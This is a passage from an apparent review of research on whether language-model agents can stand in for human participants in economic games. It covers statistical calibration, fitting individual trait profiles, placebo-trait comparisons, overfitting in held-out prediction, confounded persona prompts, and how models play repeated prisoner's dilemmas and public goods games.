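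The other condition, which is much harder to meet, is that the agents' errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose that dictators give $26 on average to an anonymous recipient and $30 to one whose name they know, while agents give $28 in both cases. The agents are within $2 of people each time, but a researcher who used them to measure the effect of knowing the name would find no effect, when the true effect is $4. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

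Manning and Horton's test doesn't address this condition. They estimate how much probability the agents give to people's choices, averaged over many games. An economist usually wants to know how behaviour changes when one feature of a game changes, and the agents could get that wrong even if their average is high.

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration instead, which combines a human sample with a larger simulated one. To estimate the average gift, for example, one can use

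estimate = H − λ(A₁ − A₂),

where H is the average among the human participants, A₁ is the average among agents that simulate those same participants, A₂ is the average in a much larger simulated sample from the same population, and λ sets how much the agents count. Suppose that 100 people give $28 on average, the agents that simulate them give $33, and 10,000 other agents give $34. With λ = 1, the estimate is 28 − (33 − 34) = $29. The agents are too generous by about $5, but this cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. What remains is their indication that the 100 participants were slightly less generous than the population as a whole.

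With a suitable λ and a large enough human sample, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human data alone, however poor the agents are. The gain in precision depends on how well the agents predict individual answers, and so far the gains have been small. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

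## Fitting individual people with trait profiles

Simulated participants add much precision to a human experiment only if each agent predicts the person it stands for. A mixture fitted to a population can't predict individuals in this way. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) instead look for one prompt per person that reproduces that person's choices in every game they played. The team is the four researchers who developed behavioural codes and Benjamin Manning, co-author of *General Social Agents*.

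Jackson and colleagues' prompts are much simpler than behavioural codes. Each is a trait profile, or "type vector", that rates the player on up to five traits. Manning and Horton had used similar ratings in their allocation games, but only for three agents that represented a whole population. Jackson and colleagues call each trait a dimension, and they mainly ask how many dimensions it takes to reproduce what people do across many different games.

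### Profiles and players

The system prompt begins "You are a player characterized by the following profile" and explains that 1 is the lowest level and 5 the highest. The ratings follow, for example:

- Altruism: 2 out of 5
- Fairness: 4 out of 5
- Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5
- Strategic Sophistication: 3 out of 5
- Trust: 2 out of 5

The user prompt contains the rules of one game. Five traits with five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 profiles. The researchers also used every smaller set of traits, which adds 25 profiles with one trait, 250 with two, 1,250 with three and 3,125 with four. They collected ten answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for every profile in every role, or about 778,000 in total.

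The human data again come from MobLab and contain 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people. Four of the five researchers have a financial interest in MobLab or Expected Parrot. The decisions cover ten roles, and each person made at most one choice in each. Seven are the roles for which Xie and colleagues wrote codes. The other three come from a Cournot game, a commons game, and the beauty contest. In the Cournot game, two oil producers each choose an output, and a larger total lowers the price for both. In the commons game, five players decide how long to fish in shared waters. As before, the data don't include the prisoner's dilemma or anyone's reactions to earlier rounds.

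When Jackson and colleagues varied one trait at a time, GPT-4.1's choices mostly changed in sensible ways. A more altruistic agent gave more as dictator, returned more as banker and contributed more to the public good, but altruism had little effect on how many boxes it opened in the bomb game. An agent with higher strategic sophistication guessed lower in the beauty contest, as a player who reasons further ahead should.

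They repeated this exercise with four newer models, with reasoning turned off: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For each of the 50 combinations of trait and role, they calculated the rank correlation between the rating and the choice. Each newer model's set of 50 correlations had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.88 with GPT-4.1's. This is good evidence that the traits push different models in similar directions, though not necessarily by similar amounts. Agreement was weaker for strategic sophistication, where at least four of the five models agreed in only 2 of 10 cases on whether the effect was positive, negative or undetectable, compared with 35 of 40 cases for the other four traits. The researchers fitted people with GPT-4.1 alone, so it is unknown whether another model would assign the same person a similar profile.

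### Matching a population

Jackson and colleagues first fitted mixtures to the distribution of human choices in each role, much as Xie and colleagues had done with codes. For each number of traits, they looked for the set that gave the lowest Wasserstein distance, averaged over the ten roles. The best single trait was risk aversion, the best pair added strategic sophistication, and the best three added trust. With these three, the agents' choices largely overlapped with people's in most roles. A fourth and fifth trait helped little, except for the proposer in the ultimatum game.

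Some roles needed even fewer traits when each role could use its own best set. Two traits were often enough to bring the mixture as close to the human data as a random sample of 1,000 people. The best single trait was fairness for the dictator and the responder, risk aversion for the investor, and strategic sophistication for the beauty contest. The beauty contest was the hardest to fit, but five traits reduced its distance from the human data by 84% compared with the default prompt.

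Jackson and colleagues conclude that three dimensions can closely match human behaviour. In this test, however, the weights could change from game to game, so a close fit is as easy to get as it was with behavioural codes. For example, a profile with high trust and low risk aversion could make up 30% of the dictators and none of the investors, although many of the same people played both roles. Testing whether three numbers can describe a person, rather than just match behaviour in each game, requires keeping the profile fixed across games.

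### Matching one person

For this task, the researchers used the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, who made 9,269 choices between them. Let y_g be a person's choice in game g, R_g the width of the range of possible choices, and a_gi(x) the i-th of the ten answers that GPT-4.1 gave in that game under profile x. If the person played G games, the matching error is

E(x) = (1/G) Σ_g [ (1/10) Σ_i |a_gi(x) − y_g| / R_g ].

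The person's profile is the x with the smallest E(x). An error of 0.1 means the agent's answers differ on average from the person's choices by 10% of the range.

Suppose a player made the five choices below. Profile A rates the player 2 for altruism and 4 for risk aversion, while profile B swaps the two ratings.

| Role (range) | Player | Profile A's answers | Error | Profile B's answers | Error |
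|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator (0–100) | $20 | $20 six times, $30 four times | 0.04 | $50 | 0.30 |
| Proposer (0–100) | $50 | $40 | 0.10 | $50 | 0.00 |
| Investor (0–100) | $10 | $20 | 0.10 | $70 | 0.60 |
| Public goods (0–20) | $10 | $5 | 0.25 | $15 | 0.25 |
| Bomb game (0–100) | 40 boxes | 30 boxes | 0.10 | 50 boxes | 0.10 |
| Average | | | **0.118** | | **0.25** |

Of the profiles compared, Profile A fits the player best. If no other profile does better, the player's error is 0.118, slightly too high to count as a match at a threshold of 0.1. Profile A also fits the public goods game poorly, which the average doesn't show. A different profile might fit that game better and others worse, since the rule uses only the average error.

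Among the real players, the median error was 0.288 under the default prompt and 0.132 with the best one-trait profile. Most of the remaining improvement came with the second and third traits, and four traits fitted slightly better than five. At the threshold of 0.1, the default prompt matched 30 people, and another 447 needed one trait. No profile matched 448 people, about a quarter of the group. Of the 1,286 people with a match, nearly 70% needed at most two traits.

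The two traits can differ from person to person. As Jackson and colleagues describe the rule, one person's best profile might contain only altruism and another's only risk aversion. The choice of trait then adds information about the person that isn't reflected in the number of dimensions.

The researchers also looked for clusters among people's best-fitting five-trait profiles. They used UMAP, which draws points with many coordinates on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together, and found fewer than a dozen clusters. The largest is close to the middle on every trait. Another, which they call "Risk-Averse and Fair", averages 4.0 for risk aversion and 4.3 for fairness, with the other traits near 3. One cluster consists of strategic risk-seekers, but none is both highly risk-averse and highly strategic.

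It is too early to treat these clusters as kinds of people. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and five or six choices give little information for picking one of 3,125 profiles. If GPT-4.1 makes nearly the same choices under many profiles, small quirks in its answers will determine which profile fits best. Fitting profiles to invented players who choose at random would show whether they cluster too.

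### Personality and placebo traits

Almost any single trait rating would produce some of the fall in median error from 0.288 to 0.132. Jackson and colleagues showed this by repeating the exercise with two other sets of traits. One was the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other was a set of placebo traits that should have nothing to do with the games: how much the player likes orange as a colour, the smell of old books and the sound of rain, how milky they take their coffee, and how much clouds interest them. To save money, they used three levels per trait for every set in this comparison.

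Even the best single placebo improved substantially on the default, whose answers hardly vary. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives $50 as dictator by default, but $50, $45 and $40 as its assigned fondness for old books rises from 1 to 3. A person who gave $30 is $20 away from the default and only $10 away from the third profile. The fit improves only because the rule has more answers to choose from, regardless of how that person feels about old books. In Manning and Horton's allocation games, by contrast, ratings for taxidermy and swimming never beat the default. There, one set of three agents had to match everybody, so variation was less useful than when each person gets their own best profile.

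Adding more economic traits kept improving the fit, while adding more placebo traits helped little, so the content of the traits does matter. With two or more traits, the economic set fitted best, and four economic traits fitted slightly better than all the Big Five traits together. The best single trait was agreeableness, which Jackson and colleagues suggest may combine parts of altruism, fairness and trust.

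That result is a little surprising because *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that personas based on personality traits clearly changed how models described themselves on personality tests, but did not consistently change their behaviour in other tasks. The economic traits may work better here because words such as "fairness" and "trust" describe the choices in the games much more directly.

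### Predicting a choice in another game

The best test of a profile is whether it predicts a choice that had no part in selecting it. Jackson and colleagues ran this test for each role in turn:

1. Take everyone who played the role and at least four others.
2. Find the profile that best matches each person's choices in the other roles.
3. Give GPT-4.1 that profile and the rules of the held-out game, and use the median of its ten answers as the prediction.
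4. Measure the gap between the prediction and the person's actual choice, as a share of the range.

They compared the errors with those of a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees. Like the profiles, this model predicts a person's choice from that person's choices in other games, but it had also learned from other people who played the target game. Its average error was 0.19. The profiles' error was 1.11 times as large, compared with 1.43 times for predicting with a randomly chosen person's choice and 1.73 times for predicting with a random number.

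The figure of 1.11 is too favourable, because the researchers picked the best number of traits for each game after seeing the held-out errors. Somebody predicting a new game would have to choose the traits beforehand. With one set of traits for all ten roles, the relative errors are as follows:

| Prediction | All roles | Dictator | Responder | Investor | Bomb game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic sophistication only | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.83 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
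| Altruism, fairness | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Altruism, fairness, trust | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| The same plus strategic sophistication | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| All five traits | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.68 |
| Random person's choice | 1.43 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Random number | 1.73 | 1.88 | 2.54 | 1.22 | 1.65 |

Even these sets were chosen as the best of their size using the same held-out results, except for the set of all five, which needed no selection.

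More traits improved the fit to choices already made but mostly worsened predictions of new ones, a typical sign of overfitting. The clearest case is the bomb game, which measures attitudes to risk. Adding risk aversion to the other four traits raised the error in that game from 1.35 to 1.68, about the same as for a random number. Apparently, the risk aversion that best explains a person's other choices poorly predicts how many boxes that person opens. Risk aversion was the most useful trait for matching populations, but none of the best smaller sets for predicting individuals include it.

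The default prompt isn't fitted to anybody, so its median error of 0.288 is a fair estimate of how it would do on a new game. The fixed sets of traits have average errors of about 0.24 to 0.26 on held-out games (1.24 and 1.35 times 0.19). The comparison is rough because the first figure is a median over people and the others are averages over choices, but the gain from the profiles looks much smaller than the fall from 0.288 to 0.132 would suggest.

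A random person's choice is also an easy benchmark to beat. Guessing the median human choice for everyone always does at least as well, because no other fixed guess has a lower average absolute error. The median's error would be 29% lower than a random person's choice if human choices followed a bell curve, and 25% lower if they were spread evenly over the range. The relative error would then be between 1.01 and 1.07 instead of 1.43. Real choices cluster at certain values, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that one guess for everyone could do as well as the profiles and almost as well as the machine-learning model. If so, people's choices in some of these games may contain little information about their choices in others, whatever method is used to predict them.

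Researchers can use a trait profile to predict a person's choices in a game that nobody has played, whereas the median guess and the machine-learning model both require human data from the target game. To test whether the profile captures anything about the individual in such a game, researchers could swap profiles between people and see how much the error rises.

A much richer description of each person may not help either. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put each full transcript into the prompt of an agent that imitated that person. The interviews improved predictions of answers to a long social survey. The agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later, compared with 71% for agents given only demographic facts.

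In five games with real money, including the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, agents given interview transcripts had about the same error as agents given demographic facts or a short self-description, and the differences weren't significant. People's own choices had a correlation of 0.99 over the two weeks, so random changes of mind can't explain the result. The two-hour interviews about people's lives seem to give the model little information about what determines their choices in these games.

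### What else changes with a trait

A trait profile may predict well for reasons other than the traits it describes. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that raising a rating from 3 to 4 could change several things inside the model at once, an objection they take from Gui and Toubia (*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, 2023).

In their own example, Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini to play a grocery customer who sees one of 40 products at a price between zero and twice the normal one. A group of 1,000 people answered similar questions. People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

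The cause seems to be the details that the prompt leaves out. When the researchers asked the model to fill them in, a higher price led it to assume that the customer had paid more last time, a competing product cost more, and the item would stay fresh longer. In a human experiment, these facts stay the same or vary at random, because the customer and the shop exist before the experimenter sets the price. An agent and its surroundings exist only in the prompt, so the model can imagine a different situation at each price.

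Gui and Toubia express the problem with two probabilities. The experimenter wants to know P(purchase | do(price)), the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price independently of everything else. The prompt can equally well be read as asking for P(purchase | price), the chance of a purchase when the price happens to be at that level. In ordinary life, a different price often comes with a different shop or a better product. A better model does not solve this, because a single answer cannot be right for both questions.

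The same problem can arise with traits. A prompt that only raises altruism may also make the simulated player more trusting, richer or more religious. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, provide direct evidence of such side effects outside economic games. They gave GPT-4o completed personality questionnaires and asked it to describe the people who had filled them in. They then changed the answers to maximize the score for psychoticism, the questionnaire's term for a tendency to be tough-minded and unconventional, and left the other scores unchanged. The share of invented people with progressive politics rose from 35% to 98%, and the share who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%. With GPT-3.5, gender barely changed in the same test, so the side effects depend on the model.

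One remedy is to specify more of the details, which a five-trait profile does to some extent, since altruism can change while the prompt holds trust and fairness fixed. But Gui and Toubia found that extra details can make an agent's choices less realistic by drawing attention to those details. When they told simulated customers the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the rival. In another test, they added measured characteristics of real people to the prompt in stages. The error was 0.225 with demographic facts alone and fell to 0.097 when they added a score for how readily the person spends money. It then rose as they added risk aversion, financial literacy and other measures, reaching 0.193 with all 30 characteristics. The held-out errors of trait profiles follow a similar pattern, and undue attention to each listed trait could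 be part of the reason.

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random and the range it comes from. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the new prompt also changes the model's role from the customer to an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement. A comparable approach for trait profiles would be to tell the model that each rating was chosen independently of the player's other characteristics.

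Jackson and colleagues respond to the objection in two ways. They first point out that as a trait's rating rises, choices usually move gradually in one direction or hardly move. The same is generally true when a second trait is held at different levels. They argue that these regular effects, together with the clustering of people around a few profiles, make it less likely that a profile is just an arbitrary label for an unrelated pattern of behaviour.

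That is a reasonable answer to the worry about arbitrary labels, but it does little to answer Gui and Toubia's objection, because an unintended change can also be smooth. In the grocery example, the previous price that the model assumed rose with the current price. If higher altruism gradually made the imagined player more trusting, investments would also rise smoothly, and it would be impossible to tell from the curve which trait was responsible.

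Their other response is to give up the literal meaning of the trait words. Even if the model takes "altruism" to mean something else, the profile still reproduces the choices. They compare this to factor analysis, a statistical method that summarises many measurements with a few underlying factors. The data can show how many factors are needed, but many definitions of those factors fit equally well. On this view, the number of traits is informative even if their names are wrong.

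This defence is sound, but it makes the result more modest. If three ratings are enough to match someone's choices, they are enough however GPT-4.1 uses them. But GPT-4.1 supplies everything else needed to turn three numbers into behaviour in ten roles, including whatever it has learned about how people play. The number of ratings therefore describes how short a prompt can be for this model, not how many traits a person has. It also does not support advice such as "raise altruism to make the agent more generous without changing anything else".

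The wording of the prompt may also matter, and Jackson and colleagues used a single template. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 personal attributes shifted the answers of six small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After rewording the prompt, they found that in all six models the effects measured under the old wording predicted answers to new questions less well than effects estimated again under the new wording. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often weakened the predictions less. Larger models may be more stable, but a fitted profile could still be partly specific to the sentence that introduces it.

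Measuring the traits in people first is one way to give the ratings a firmer meaning. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) describes ultimatum-game agents whose traits come from Econographics, a dataset of behavioural measurements of real individuals. Jackson and colleagues instead infer the traits from play. If people who scored high on a separate measure of risk aversion also tended to receive profiles with high risk aversion, there would be much better reason to take the term "risk aversion" literally.

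## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games

The human data behind behavioural codes and trait profiles contain no reactions to earlier rounds, so even a perfect fit to the public goods game only matches people's opening contributions. But many experiments on cooperation last ten rounds or more, and their main result is that people start by contributing about half their money and end up contributing much less.

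An agent can match people's first-round choices and still play later rounds differently from them. Suppose four players with $20 each contribute $10 in the first round, and in every later round each contributes the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. Contributions stay at $10 however long the game lasts. If one of the four instead never contributes, the other three still open with $10, but they give $6.67 in the second round, $4.44 in the third and about 26 cents in the tenth. To reproduce a human group, agents must respond to one another as people do, and the group must contain the right mix of players.

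### Matching the first round but not the last

Bin Tareaf measured how far repeated play departs from human play when nobody tries to steer it. The tests used twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the public goods game, four copies of a model each received 20 points a round for ten rounds, and every point in the pool paid 0.4 points to each player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies played ten rounds with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt contained a plain persona, neutral wording and a table of up to five previous rounds. Most models played thirty games of each kind, with these average results:

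| | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (benchmark) | 50% | 15% | 20–50% |
| Conditional-cooperator rule | 48% | 7% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 50% | 89% | 7% |
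| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% | 94% |
| R1-Distill 7B | – | – | 73% |

Of the eleven models with enough data, eight passed the equivalence test for first-round contributions, but none passed for last-round contributions. Seven of those eight contributed more in the last round than in the first, and the eighth, Qwen3 14B, gave exactly half throughout. Only Qwen3 32B's contributions fell, and they started far too low. Using the more lenient benchmark of 27% implied by Burton-Chellew and West's average decline would not change the last-round result, since no model came within ten percentage points of it.

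In the prisoner's dilemma, ten of the twelve models cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, and the other two cooperated in at most 7%.

In the same environment, the table's conditional-cooperator rule, a simple formula that economists derived from human experiments, reproduced the decline that the models did not show. Players who gave about 81% of what the others gave in the previous round would produce a fall of the same size, since 0.48 × 0.81⁹ is about 0.07. Bin Tareaf also tried a learning rule that repeats actions that paid well. It cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, within the human range, but its public goods contributions fell by only 3 percentage points. This small fall is weak evidence against Burton-Chellew and West's learning account, because how fast such a rule learns depends on its settings.

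All these comparisons with people use the plain persona. Bin Tareaf also tried other prompts, including a prosocial persona, a self-interested one and an instruction to reason step by step, but only to check how stable the results were. None was fitted to human data. The effects on cooperation were large. The self-interested persona took Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B from full cooperation to none, and step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3 8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points. Just listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 points.

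But for seven of the eleven models, none of the changes to the public goods prompt produced the decline in contributions seen in people. It seems much easier to change how much these models cooperate than to change how their cooperation develops over the rounds, although no one was trying to change how it develops.

### Personalities in repeated games

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) steered how models played a repeated game. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire, then had each model play 100 games of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs, against each of five scripted opponents. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one played tit for tat. The fifth played grim trigger, which meant it cooperated until the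 model first defected and then defected for the rest of the game.

All three models scored about 4.25 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.7 for people. When the researchers put a model's own scores in its prompt, it cooperated more. This lost GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o points, because much of their extra cooperation was with the opponents that defected or chose at random. By contrast, GPT-5 cooperated almost all the time with the three opponents that rewarded cooperation or always cooperated, but hardly any more than before with the one that always defected.

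The change in GPT-5 did not clearly make its play more human. Without the scores, it often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, and people also tend to defect more in the final round. With the scores, it cooperated close to 100% of the time, which leaves little room for final-round defection, so the prompt probably removed one of the more human features of its play.

Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. The other four traits had little effect, and the researchers conclude that agreeableness is the main influence on cooperation.

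That result depends a lot on the wording of the prompt, which translates each score into a sentence. An agreeableness score of 1 becomes "highly competitive and skeptical", with a strong priority on self-interest, while a score of 4.25 becomes "generally cooperative and trusting". The sentences for the other traits describe things like planning, worry and new experiences, which unsurprisingly matter less in this game.

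Constant defection also serves self-interest poorly against partners who retaliate, a weakness that Phelps and Russell's selfish role shared. Here, always defecting earns 14 points against tit for tat or grim trigger, while cooperating until the last round earns 32. A low agreeableness score thus works more like an instruction to defect than a motive the agent pursues over ten rounds. Sakai and colleagues describe personality prompts as biasing behaviour rather than fully controlling it. That description fits high agreeableness, under which GPT-5 still limited its cooperation with defectors, but not low agreeableness.

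In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) gave personality prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large in a three-player, ten-round public goods game. In each round, an agent either contributed 10 units or kept them, and the program multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before sharing it equally. At a factor of 2.0, a contribution returns 6.67 units to the contributor, a net loss of 3.33. The prompt could describe an agent as cooperative or selfish and give the likelihood that the others were either. It also included the full history and instructed every agent to maximise its own payoff, which fits poorly with a cooperative personality.

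Agents prompted to be selfish contributed about 2% of the time with Claude, 1% with Mistral and never with GPT-4o. The researchers interpret Claude's 2% as a prosocial tendency that persists despite the prompt, but such a low rate is weak evidence for that. Cooperative agents contributed much more, though how much depended on the language of the prompt. The gap between English and Vietnamese reached 29 percentage points, and GPT-4o was the model most sensitive to language.

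In this experiment, average contributions began at roughly 40–60% and dropped towards the end, more steeply in Vietnamese. This decline resembles the one seen in people. Since selfish agents hardly ever contributed, most of it probably came from cooperative agents who stopped contributing. They may have been reacting to free riders, as conditional cooperators do, or they may have followed the instruction to maximise their own payoff more closely as the end approached. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how human-like the pattern is without human players under the same conditions.

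### Fixed and changing partners

For the prisoner's dilemma, there is a direct comparison with people over a much longer game. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, used data from an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people played 100 rounds. People who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, while those whose partners changed cooperated only 28.5% of the time. The difference makes sense, because only a lasting partner can return a favour or retaliate later. (The higher figure also lies outside Bin Tareaf's human range of 20–50%, so that range is a doubtful test for repeated games, though only R1-Distill, at 73%, would come anywhere near 56% either.)

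The researchers tested five small open models: Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B. They called the actions "blue" and "yellow" to hide the name of the game, and used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. When the partner was fixed, the prompt listed every earlier round. It also described the player as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". This description was the researchers' only attempt to make the models play more like people, and they did not tune it.

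Qwen cooperated in every round, whether its partner was fixed or changing. Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, the largest drop of any model. Falcon stayed above 87% in both conditions. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, whereas people cooperate less.

Phi's average cooperation rate is misleading. Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners, or 39% overall, while people averaged about 42% over both conditions. A test that pooled the conditions would rate Phi as a close match, even though changing partners, the only thing the experimenters varied, raised Phi's cooperation and lowered people's.

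The experiment can't isolate the effect of memory, because it has no condition with a fixed partner but no memory. In the other condition, the agent had no history with a particular partner and faced an opponent with no memory, so several things changed at once. The results also appear to come from a single 100-round game per model and condition, whereas each condition had more than 90 human players.

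Qwen's perfect record of cooperation is also hard to interpret, because its payoff of 300 points shows that its opponent cooperated every time too. Without a defection to respond to, an agent that always cooperates behaves the same as one that would retaliate against the first defection.

### Whether agents react to one another

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that a model learns in training to associate each type of game with a certain depth of reasoning. The decline would then be missing because the model keeps to that depth for the whole game and doesn't revise its expectations as it sees what the other players do.

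Teo had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play a ten-round public goods game under 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training stage and framing. The human comparison group, 96 people in St. Gallen, reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, out of an endowment of 20. The models' contributions rose at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

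The prompts in this comparison differed only in framing. One described the players as teammates, another as rivals, and a third was neutral. Framing had no significant effect on the decline in contributions. Contributions did fall in a few combinations, all with the 3-billion-parameter model under the competitive framing, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round.

Teo also told agents what the others would contribute and asked how much they would contribute in response. The 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, depending on the temperature. Human conditional cooperators typically give 0.5 to 0.7 more. Teo concludes that the model has a human-like response to others but doesn't use it to update its play from round to round.

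Flat contributions do not prove this, because each group consisted of identical agents. For example, if every agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each stays there (4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10), even though every agent is responding to the others. Human groups contain free riders, who lower the others' contributions.

The level-k explanation doesn't suit this game well either. A self-interested player above level 0 contributes nothing regardless of what the others do, so the size of a contribution doesn't show how many steps ahead the player has thought. The more useful part of Teo's account is the claim that models recall a pattern for a familiar kind of game without working out what the current one requires.

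The evidence on that question is mixed. The 32-billion-parameter model sensibly contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, it kept contributing as before at all but one temperature. Other models do react to the final round, sometimes without a reason. Bin Tareaf ran a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always pays more. Qwen3 32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were playing the ordinary game. This supports the idea that models recall a pattern, but contradicts any general claim that they ignore which round they are in.

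A clearer way to test whether an agent reacts to its partners is to place it among players who follow fixed rules. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using one newer model from each of five developers, all without personas: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, they all lose their remaining money with probability p.

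If players share the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing the money. Contributing is therefore better for the group only if p is above one half. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models gave about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. Human groups, by contrast, reach the target mainly when the risk is high.

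With scripted partners, the models did little better. If the other five never contribute, one player can't reach the target alone, and if they always give 4, they reach it without help. Giving nothing is the best response in both cases, but no model consistently gave nothing. When asked in a separate call, several models could identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, but their contributions barely changed. Qwen 2.5 showed a similar gap between its answers to hypothetical questions and its play.

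Prompting helped somewhat. When the instructions said that only the player's own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving an equal share at high risk. Still, "static" is too strong for models in general, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly distinguished cooperators from defectors in Sakai and colleagues' two-player games.

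In some public goods experiments, players can pay to take money from others after each round. People mostly respond to this option by contributing more, but some agents contribute less. In the human results that Teo cites, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. The Qwen 2.5 agents' final contributions fell slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In Bin Tareaf's tests, contributions fell in four of nine models, by as much as 53% of the endowment, and they fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

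Part of the reason may be that agents punish the wrong players. Three of Teo's six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, and this did not seem to be retaliation for earlier punishment. Only the largest model mainly punished low contributors. These patterns changed with the wording, so they need replication, but they suggest that giving agents the same options as people is not enough to make groups of them behave the same way.

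### Whether a prompt could close the gap

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that the difference between models and people is permanent. This is a theoretical paper without new experiments, and its central claim takes the form of two equations:

human choice = s + δ

model's choice = s

Here s is the choice that standard game theory prescribes, and δ is the human departure from it, which Teo attributes to people's limited ability to calculate. A model's training data contains the solutions to famous games, so the model can retrieve s without calculating and produces no δ. Teo concludes that "no amount of prompt engineering" will remove this difference between models and people.

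This is wrong as a claim about choices in one-shot games. Xie and colleagues' mixture for the dictator game matched the human data almost as closely as a random sample of people did. Its weights were fitted to that same data, but Manning and Horton's agents also predicted people's choices better than the default did in games invented after the prompts were tuned.

The equation for models often fails even without special prompts. In the dictator game, the theoretical prediction s is to give $0, so GPT-4's equal split departed further from theory than the average human gift does. In the prisoner's dilemma, s is defection, yet most of Bin Tareaf's models nearly always cooperated. Teo's own review of fifteen studies finds that models tend to be fairer and more cooperative than people in bargaining and cooperation games, the opposite of what the equations imply. The equations fit better in the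 beauty contest, where models choose closer to the equilibrium than people do.

Teo anticipates the objection that prompts can produce human-like choices, and replies that a prompted model only recombines examples of human behaviour from its training data and doesn't calculate under human limits. That may be true, but it changes the claim into one about how models reach their choices. A researcher who only needs the choices to match has no reason to care how the model reaches them, unless the copying fails in situations with few examples to copy.

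Teo proposes several tests to detect the difference, including whether choices depend on the player's own earlier choices and whether they stay the same when the wording changes. Swapping two actions had a 58-point effect, which suggests that default play would do badly on the second test. However, Teo excludes prompts that invite human-like behaviour from the tests, so the results could not show that such prompts are bound to fail.

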